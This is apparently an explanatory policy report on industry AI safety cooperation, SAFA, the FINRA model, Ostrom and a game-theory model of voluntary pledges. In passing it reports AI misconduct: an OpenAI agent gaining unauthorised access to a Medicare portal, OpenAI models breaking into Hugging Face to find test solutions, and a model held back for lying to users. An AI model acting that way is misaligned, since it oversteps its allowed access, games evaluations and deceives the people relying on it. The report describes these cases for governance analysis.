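# Industry Collaboration on AI Safety and the Role of Government

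## Industry safety bodies and the forms government involvement can take

An industry body on AI safety is an organisation that competing AI companies set up or fund to do safety work together. The companies share research on how their models fail, agree on good practice and sometimes write standards. The Partnership on AI dates from 2016 and has academics and charities among its members. The Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023 and admits only companies, mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. No public authority oversees either body.

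In 2026 three frontier developers began planning another body, which led to a dispute about government's role. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed the idea in July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a US standards body that would test the most capable models before release, with industry paying most of the cost and the federal government overseeing the work. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes as an industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government oversight. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI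 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead "on their own, without government oversight" and hoped to launch by early 2027. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that this plan stalled because too few of Trump's officials backed a draft executive order. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same report, puts more weight on public opposition to the order from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before government went any further. All of this rests on unnamed sources,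 and by early December 2026 there was no reliable report that the standards body had launched.

### Why competitors cooperate on safety

An accident at one AI company has consequences for the others. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). On 10 November the Australian government published the recommendations of its review of the incident. The same day it announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company operating in the country (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI's rivals had no part in the incident but would answer to the same new regulator.

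Some safety knowledge is also expensive to produce, and there is no point in producing it twice. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, and many AI companies have their own scale for rating how bad a jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft of a common scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains the method. Raters give each jailbreak zero to three points on each of four counts: how much dangerous ability it adds beyond what an attacker could get elsewhere, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The score for added ability caps the other three, so a jailbreak that adds nothing new scores low even if it is easy to find and use. The draft covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum has advised against relying on it before the consultation ends. Still, a team repairing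 a flaw could use one scale across several companies' models.

Caution can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose two developers could each delay a release by three months for more testing. Neither loses ground if both delay, but if only one does, the other takes its customers. Each would prefer that both delay rather than neither, but each does best by releasing while its rival waits, so both release unless they can hold each other to a promise. A company that benefits from others' restraint like this is a free rider. Hassabis describes the industry as being in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ* reports a remedy suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would all promise to keep their models below a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour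 to a specified level. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

These motives do not all need the same institutions. A company gives up very little by adopting a common jailbreak scale, so that kind of cooperation needs little enforcement. A promise to delay is harder to sustain, because a company gains most from breaking it when all the others keep it.

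When the Partnership on AI began, Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that it was at least partly an attempt to defuse public concern about AI. Ten years later, according to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said of SAFA that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation. Such organisations can still be useful, but founding one is poor evidence that anybody's conduct has changed.

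### Three kinds of body

Companies, academics and civil society groups share membership and governance of the Partnership on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it with a ten-member board and planned to fill half the seats from universities and non-profits. According to an older edition of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it had more than 50 member organisations and was funded by company dues and foundation grants. It mostly produces recommended practices and public discussion, and it does not lobby.

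The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded membership body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it to promote safety research and work out best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Membership* page says that firms must prove they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale to join, which rules out universities and charities. Members also share information that they would not publish. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell each other about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page.

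Technical standards and benchmark groups do narrower work with a wider membership, and most of their funding comes from company dues and sponsorship. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics best known for speed tests of AI hardware, publishes a benchmark that grades chatbots on their answers to hazardous prompts. The Coalition for Secure AI, which Google, Microsoft and others set up in 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS Open, produces guidance and open-source tools for protecting AI systems from attack.

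SAFA would not fit neatly into any of these categories. Its founders are a club, smaller than the Forum, but it plans to do the work of a standards group and some of the work of a regulator: setting standards for testing before release, writing rules for reporting incidents, and certifying outside auditors.

### Five degrees of government involvement

1. None. Companies deal only with each other. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating an agreement to stress-test each other's commercially available models. It would be legally binding, but as a contract: either company could take the other to court over a breach, and no regulator would have a say.

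2. Convening. Officials bring companies together and perhaps sign the result alongside them, while the companies make voluntary commitments, public promises about safety that carry no legal penalty of their own. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed such an accord at the White House, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Officials and signatories met again on 3 December. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Paris call of November 2026 is an international example. Six states and ten AI companies signed it, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and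 security* notes that nobody has yet explained how its promises will be enforced.

3. Technical partnership. Government scientists test models, or develop tests with the companies, by consent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this, as does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. Consent can lapse. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. AISI had regained access by October, according to a line in thezvi, in *AI #190*, a weekly newsletter.

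4. Supervision of an industry body. The industry writes and applies the rules, and a public authority oversees the body and can overrule it. This is supervised self-regulation, as opposed to plain self-regulation, where no public authority stands above the industry. FINRA works this way. In AI the example is still a proposal, the "federally overseen" body in Hassabis's essay.

5. Binding rules. A public authority can enforce a legal duty with a penalty or a ban. The EU, California and New York all have laws of this kind for frontier models, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, shows how legislators decided which models to cover. They counted the arithmetic operations that go into training, and set the line at 10^25 in the EU and at 10^26 in the two states. Australia's plan would add a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", though the government has not yet published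 a bill.

A company can be subject to several of these forms of involvement at once, and a scheme can move from one to another. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. That binding rule would require legislation, because an industry body has no power to close a national market.

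### Two claims that the dispute runs together

The claim that safety cooperation can work without government might mean that it can work without any government participation, or only that it can work without binding law. The first claim is much stronger. The White House accord, the Paris call and every model test that AISI and CAISI carry out involve government, so they are compatible only with the second.

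In press accounts of SAFA, "without government oversight" means that no authority would supervise the body, but the phrase can be misread as meaning that officials are not involved. According to 李, the White House told the companies to settle standards among themselves, and the working group is still discussing how to divide the testing with CAISI. SAFA's founders would also still be subject to European and Californian law.

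At least two of SAFA's three founders also want AI legislation. While OpenAI was planning SAFA, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called on the US government to set safety standards and create a regulator, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation in November, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports. Zuckerberg opposes both industry-wide coordination and public control, yet Meta signed the White House accord. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, but Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. He objects to who writes the rules, rather than to rules themselves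 or to working with rivals when governments take part.

Evidence about whether government should participate also has to be separated from evidence about whether participation should be compulsory. If AISI's scientists find a danger that a developer missed, that is a reason for government to participate, but it has little bearing on compulsion. Anthropic's refusal in September is directly relevant to compulsion.

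### What "enough" could mean

People who disagree about whether industry cooperation is sufficient often have different purposes in mind for it. The least demanding purpose is to spread good practice among companies that are willing to be careful, some of which don't know how or know less than their rivals. Cooperation is sufficient for this purpose if it changes what members do and if the practice also reaches developers who aren't members.

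Detecting danger requires someone to find the problem and tell people who can act on it, even when the finding embarrasses the developer. Whoever does this needs access to the model, technical skill and freedom to report. The Medicare incident shows how reporting can fall short. The agent got into the portal in June, the Australian prime minister made the incident public on 23 September, and his government called the disclosure inadequate. Tests can also miss dangers if developers know them in advance and tune their models to pass, so Hassabis wants the standards body eventually to write tests that developers never see.

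The hardest job is to stop a company that will not stop itself. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal testing showed that the model did not meet its safety standards and was adept at lying to users. This is some evidence in favour of OpenAI's internal checks, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer got the same results and released the model anyway. Other members could expel or denounce that developer, which would somewhat damage its reputation, but the model would still be on the market. It is not known what SAFA could do in that case because, as Stan points out, its enforcement powers have not been set out.

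An arrangement can do well on one of these tests and fail another. For example, every developer might adopt a shared scale for rating jailbreaks without it stopping any releases, and a law could set heavy penalties even though the regulator is unable to recognise a dangerous model.

### Timeline, September 2016 to December 2026

- 28 September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI.
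- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum.
- 28 March 2025: The Forum announces its members' information-sharing agreement.
- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 14 July 2026: Hassabis proposes a US standards body under federal oversight.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google.
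- 24 September 2026: The Information reports that the three companies plan to go ahead without government oversight.
- 29 September 2026: Six technology companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- 10 November 2026: Australia announces plans for binding safety rules and a new regulator.
- 3 December 2026: The White House and the accord's signatories set dates for auditors and internal controls.

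## The case for leaving safety cooperation to companies and researchers

Several people who run or work for AI companies think the companies should handle safety themselves, either permanently or until governments understand the technology better. Some want developers to organise and restrain each other without waiting for a regulator. Others think each developer already has enough reason to be careful, so even organised cooperation is mostly unnecessary. Both groups can use the same few arguments against early regulation.

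### The arguments against early regulation

Developers have the models, the engineers who trained them and the computing power to test them. A public agency has to recruit such people and depends on the companies for access. People who have never run a frontier model will probably write worse tests for it than the people who built it. *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told a Salesforce conference in September 2026 that safety is an engineering problem and not a legal one. The Straits Times reports that Hassabis's testing body would need industry money to attract world-class technical staff and pay for computing. But Hassabis also wanted federal oversight. Developers can do the testing while somebody else checks what they do with the results.

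Companies can also act faster than legislatures. A developer can change its testing practice as soon as its managers agree, whereas a statute usually takes years. After the Medicare incident of June 2026, Australia did not announce that it would legislate until November, and it still had no bill by early December. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, writes that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". His remark appears in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the comments that AI company employees attached to an open letter in July. If Perez is right, a statute could be several generations of models out of date when it takes effect. However, a company can also drop a precaution as quickly as it adopted it, without anyone outside the company having to agree.

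An industry body can also work across borders, because its members can follow the same practice in every country where they sell a model, while a national legislature has authority over only one country. This advantage is limited, since governments can reach foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in their market, as the EU does. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum are also all American companies, as are Amazon and Meta, which joined later. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, comments in akrolsmir's copy that coordination between American labs could be straightforward, but that the race with China is a much larger threat.

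The last argument is that early rules lock in mistakes. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He still thinks most current proposals are premature, according to a podcast summary by Wiblin. Ball would rely on technical defences and private governance until the problem is clearer, because heavy-handed regulation could entrench a poor arrangement. The training-compute thresholds in European, Californian and New York law are an example of this risk. If developers find ways to make models more capable without using more computation in training, those thresholds will miss dangerous models until somebody changes them.

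Some people who want the US government to prepare for a slowdown share part of this fear. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* requires that any intervention not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

### Schulman: developers should start first

John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants developers to cooperate. He was one of more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if necessary. He would prefer labs to design these tools voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

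Schulman's own words are milder. He writes that he would like labs to begin this design work of their own accord, "even before the USG [US government] gets involved", and at the same time he signed a request for government support. His words support the claim that companies needn't wait for government, but he doesn't claim that they can do without it.

His other reason for signing was to establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A developer willing to delay a release if its rivals do the same must believe that they will. A public list of signatories from competing companies makes that easier to believe, and producing one doesn't require a regulator.

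*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, outlines what such a mechanism could look like. Developers had already let an outside team test GPT-4 and two versions of Claude for dangerous capabilities before release. The team found none, but it remained unclear what anyone should do if a later test found some. Under the proposal, all frontier developers would pause certain research and development after such a finding.

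Other signatories worry about what government would do with its power. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes that governance tools "will not be expansive or excessive", and his colleague Joseph Krisciunas is "deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful". Krisciunas still thinks governments need to understand what is coming and act in their citizens' interests.

### Zuckerberg and Huang: each company can look after itself

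Mark Zuckerberg doesn't think developers need to wait for each other. On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg wrote that each developer has both the "responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safe training allows. *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the "significant liability" companies face if their models cause harm. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him on a commercial incentive as well: "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". On this view, a company that neglects alignment, the work of getting models to do what people intend, will lose customers to one that doesn't.

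Zuckerberg cites Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same. He accepts outside scrutiny, and *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him calling for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators". In an August essay, he warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who shares that worry has reason to distrust a joint slowdown run by the leading labs.

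If an agent ignores its user's instructions, the user can switch to another one, but customers are a much weaker check on harm to others. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. According to The Decoder, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test they were taking. No customer had chosen those models, so none could punish OpenAI by switching. Liability might still apply, but it depends on law and courts, so Zuckerberg's argument relies on government, though not on a new regulator.

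People inside Meta disagree as well. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledge that no lab can realistically slow down alone. The Muse delay shows that Meta could hold back one product for a few months, but it is weak evidence about a delay that would make a company lose its place at the frontier. Meta also has a stake in the outcome. Platformer notes that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI regulation and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. That is a reason to examine Zuckerberg's evidence closely, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

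Huang makes a similar case more bluntly. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said at the Salesforce conference, according to Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. He thinks market forces are enough, and that a company should pause if its product isn't safe or its development is getting out of control. Later that month he said that labs unable to control their systems should shut down, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026) reports. So Huang accepts that some AI work should stop, but in these remarks he doesn't say who would stop a company that disagreed with him about its own safety.

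President Trump has called warnings about AI risk "hoaxes". After the White House meeting of 29 September he said, "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The accord he and six executives signed that day began from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". But Trump and the executives also agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

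### Ostrom's conditions for governing without the state

The best-known academic support for self-government comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had managed shared resources for centuries without state control or private ownership. Many economists had assumed that people would ruin a shared pasture or fishery without one or the other. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared alpine meadows than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine.

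Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lived arrangements tended to meet. Three are especially relevant to AI:

- Clear membership. Everybody knows who may use the resource, and the group can keep others out.
- Monitoring. The users, or people who answer to them, check who is following the rules.
- Graduated sanctions. A first or minor breach brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated breaches bring larger ones.

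She also found that rules should suit local circumstances, that users should have a say in changing them, that disputes should be cheap to settle, and that large systems need several layers of organisation. The remaining condition is that government accepts the users' right to organise, so the communities Ostrom studied were able to govern themselves partly because officials allowed it.

The comparison with AI is weak in one respect. Villagers who overgraze a meadow lose their own grazing, so they have a strong motive to watch each other, whereas much of the harm from a careless AI developer may fall on people outside the industry. AI companies do share public trust and freedom from stricter law, however, and one company's accident can make the others lose both.

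### A model in which voluntary commitments work

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model the AI race as a contest between two developers for a large prize B that takes about W rounds of work to reach. In each round, a developer either takes precautions at a cost c or skips them, which costs nothing and multiplies its speed by s > 1. The developers also split a small benefit each round in proportion to their speed. If a developer that skips precautions wins, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability p.

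When the prize B is much larger than the other costs and benefits, two careful developers each earn about B/2W per round, where W is the number of rounds a careful developer needs to finish. Two reckless developers, who work s times as fast but risk a disaster with probability p, each earn about (1 − p)sB/2W. The pair therefore does better by being careful when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a reckless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize, worth about (1 − p)sB/W per round, and the careful one gets almost nothing. If developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well, as the model assumes, care spreads without intervention only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). Between the two thresholds, recklessness spreads even though both developers would be better off if both were careful. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this range runs from a disaster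 probability of about 33% to about 78%.

Punishing every developer that skips precautions helps inside the gap. Below the gap, where the danger is lower, the same punishment discourages risks that would have been worth taking on average, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could punish only when the danger was high, but that is hard to estimate early in a technology's life.

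Han and colleagues instead propose a voluntary pledge that takes effect only if both developers sign. A developer that signs and then skips precautions is slowed down as punishment, while one that never signed is not punished. In their simulations, developers that refuse the pledge and take risks do best when danger is low. When danger is somewhat higher, developers that keep the pledge and punish those that break it do best. When danger is higher still, developers take precautions without any pledge.

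These results depend on the punishment. The other developer can impose it, losing some of its own speed, or an outside institution can. Han and colleagues give the European Union and the United Nations as examples. The pledge works well when the punisher loses 0.3 units of speed and the cheat loses 1, but when both lose 1, some developers that sign and cheat survive. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's reputation, and mention legal contracts as a way to secure compliance. The model also assumes that every breach is detected, which makes enforcement easier than it would be in practice. Their paper supports letting companies choose whether to commit, but only if someone enforces the commitments.

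The model also leaves out harm to the public. If a disaster happens, the only loss is the reckless developer's winnings. That is why, with the speed advantage of 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster is a risk worth taking in the model. If the model included harm to everyone else, fewer risks would be worth taking and there would be less over-regulation to avoid.

### How the AI bodies measure up

Firms have to qualify to join the Frontier Model Forum, so its membership is clear in one sense. But the Forum can't keep others out of the field, and a company with enough money and chips can train a powerful model without joining. The Partnership on AI is open to a much wider range of organisations, many of which train no frontier models, so its membership list gives little information about who has agreed to which restraints.

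Monitoring is only partial. The Forum's information-sharing agreement is useful, but it relies on each company to report on itself, as if each villager in Törbel counted his own cows. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating to stress-test each other's models would be closer to what Ostrom described, because a rival has a motive to find faults. But it would cover only commercially available models, and the Hugging Face break-in involved one that OpenAI hadn't released. SAFA's plan to certify outside auditors could also help once the body exists.

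Graduated sanctions are the weakest point. Neither the Partnership nor the Forum is known to have a scale of penalties for members that break a safety promise, and SAFA's founders haven't set out its enforcement powers. Expulsion is too harsh for a small breach, and it would cut the other members off from information about the company they have most reason to worry about. Companies could fix some of this without new laws, for example by publishing a list of penalties and agreeing to pay them.

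### What the view depends on

Schulman's position needs the least to be true, because he wants government support as well. The stronger claim, that companies and researchers can manage without a regulator, depends on several matters of fact:

- Developers pass on what they learn about dangers, including findings that embarrass them.
- Companies use their freedom to revise safety practices mostly to tighten them, even when a rival is ahead.
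- Every developer able to build a dangerous model joins, or those that stay out are too far behind to matter. In Han and colleagues' main model, even developers willing to sign skip precautions when the other side refuses.
- Members can detect a breach and make it cost more than it gains.
- On Zuckerberg's version, customers and courts punish carelessness soon enough to affect what companies do before a release, and also what they do with models they never sell.
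- On Ball's version, the problem takes shape while there is still time to regulate it. Han and colleagues cite an old difficulty here, which David Collingridge described in 1980: people can't predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control.

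## The case for an industry-run regulator under government supervision

Neither the Partnership on AI nor the Frontier Model Forum is known to have a scale of penalties, and a member that resented a penalty could leave. By contrast, the law requires American stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, a private body that can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can overrule FINRA. People who want a similar system for AI hope to combine the industry's money and engineers with the government's power to make every developer take part.

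### How FINRA works

FINRA is a not-for-profit organisation that oversees more than 624,000 brokers. It is not part of the government, and its money comes from member fees instead of taxes, according to FINRA's *2025 industry snapshot*.

A new firm that wants to buy and sell shares for the public must register with the SEC and then join FINRA. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bars most trading by a broker "unless such broker or dealer is a member of a securities association" registered under the act (as reprinted by CustomsMobile). There are narrow exceptions, but for an ordinary brokerage that association is FINRA. The firm pays FINRA's fees, registers its staff, and must follow FINRA's rules as well as federal securities law.

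FINRA drafts those rules with advice from committees of its members. It then sends each proposal to the SEC, which generally invites public comment before approving or rejecting it, as FINRA's *serving investors and members* (2024) explains. Changes to fees and some minor rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules.

FINRA's examiners check whether a firm complies with the rules. If they find a breach, enforcement staff can settle with the firm or bring a complaint before a hearing panel, which can censure, fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. On appeal, the SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but can't increase it.

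People from outside the industry, called public governors, hold most of the seats on FINRA's board. According to FINRA's *what we do*, they must have no material business relationship with a brokerage. The other seats go to FINRA's chief executive and to people from member firms of different sizes. The SEC regularly examines FINRA, and every three years the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

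### What FINRA owes to statute

Without any help from Congress, a group of brokers could write rules, inspect each other, collect fees and even agree to pay fines, as members of many private clubs do. But they couldn't stop a broker from resigning and staying in business. That power comes from the Exchange Act. The Act also lets the SEC reject a rule and lets brokers appeal to the SEC, under the U.S. Code section *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. Another section, *Registered securities associations*, sets the terms on which an association can register, such as having fair disciplinary procedures.

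Congress first provided for industry-run associations of brokers in 1938, but it didn't require brokers to join one until 1983. In between, members could refuse non-members the discounts they gave each other, so staying out was expensive. From the 1960s, the SEC also directly regulated brokers that didn't join FINRA's predecessor. This history suggests that an AI body could begin with voluntary membership, as long as developers that stay out lose something by it.

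Government supervision also protects the brokers. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it likely that a private body could not lawfully put a company out of business without a government agency reviewing the decision first. An industry-run AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would probably face the same objection.

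### What Hassabis proposed

In an essay of 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body with the general form of FINRA, though he leaves much of the detail open. The body would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update as models improve. Any company with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether its models are open-weight (available for anyone to download and run). Models that score below the threshold, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt.

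Hassabis writes that the board of this industry-funded body should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said independent members should be the majority, alongside people from industry and government. This is close to FINRA's arrangement.

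The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Government agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was involved. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every quarter at first, because models soon score so well on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them. Developers would have a say only in the early tests, before the body switched to secret ones. Frontier Labs would also be encouraged to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

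The review before release would take up to 30 days and would be voluntary at first. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", the review would become compulsory for sale in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who runs the safety non-profit LawZero, understands the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Hassabis gives a condition for making the system mandatory but no date, and he doesn't say who would decide whether the condition had been met. If developers had a say in that decision, they could keep the system voluntary by finding fault with the tests. Hassabis also doesn't mention fines or appeals. The only real penalty he proposes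 is exclusion from the American market, which is so severe that a regulator might hesitate to use it for a minor breach.

The best argument for Hassabis's plan may be what happened the month before. The Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios. OpenAI then agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". For these companies, the realistic alternative to a supervised industry body was a government that might act at any time under unwritten rules, so they had good commercial reasons to prefer published tests and a 30-day limit.

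### From the White House to a private plan

The proposal quickly attracted support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The SEC would have supervised the new body.

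Kahn justifies the choice of the SEC by saying that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. This is too strong, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders. However, neither agency's statute requires AI developers to join such an organisation. An executive order could have told agencies to work with an industry body, and the White House might have used export controls to pressure developers, but making membership compulsory, as it is for brokers, would have required an act of Congress.

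The draft order stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. By then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to each other. Their discussions began before Dario Amodei called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. A report later that month said they would set up SAFA without government oversight.

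SAFA would have four jobs, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises that report:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how the developers' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice
- set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and companies

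The third job gets less attention than the others but could be useful. Nobody can show that a developer broke a promise to test a model "appropriately" before release, but outsiders could check if SAFA defined the tests and the deadline. The definition would help even if SAFA had no power to punish anyone, because journalists, customers and courts could use it too.

The working group also hasn't settled whether SAFA should test models itself, who may join or which developers its standards would cover. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The group has discussed possible chief executives, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under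 Biden. It had not yet approached some of the people on its lists.

One possible scientific adviser is Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testers at CAISI and also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He may be an excellent adviser, but a rule like FINRA's for public governors would bar him from an independent seat on SAFA's board. No such rule has been reported for SAFA.

The table compares what FINRA can do with what is known of the plan for SAFA.

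| Power | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies join | Yes, by federal law | No; membership terms undecided |
| Raise money | Fees that members must pay | No funding plan reported |
| Write rules | Yes, but the SEC must approve most of them | Yes, with no public authority to approve them |
| Inspect | Examines member firms | Would certify auditors; its own testing role is undecided |
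| Punish | Censure, fine, suspend or expel | Not set out |
| Hear appeals | Internal council, then the SEC and the courts | None reported |

SAFA resembles FINRA mostly in the work it would do, and differs in nearly everything that FINRA gets from statute. The plan began as self-regulation under government supervision and has become ordinary self-regulation, although some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable.

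### Whether SAFA exists yet

As of early December 2026, SAFA is best treated as a plan. A news aggregator stated in October that it had launched, but none of the three companies is known to have announced this. The closest thing to a first-hand statement is still OpenAI's confirmation in September, reported by The Straits Times, that it was working on a standards body.

The White House accord is moving faster. Its signatories, who include SAFA's three founders, are due to hire external auditors by the end of December. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement reported by Channel NewsAsia. If they keep to this timetable and SAFA launches in the new year, they will have chosen their auditors before SAFA has decided who qualifies as one. That could make it awkward for SAFA to adopt a standard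 that its founders' auditors would fail.

### Private regulators with a public licence

FINRA is a single body whose members are the firms it regulates. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different way to combine private expertise with public authority. Under their scheme, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate for a certain type of accident. It then licenses several private regulators that show they can achieve those results. Each AI company must hire one and obey its rules. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and can revoke their licences.

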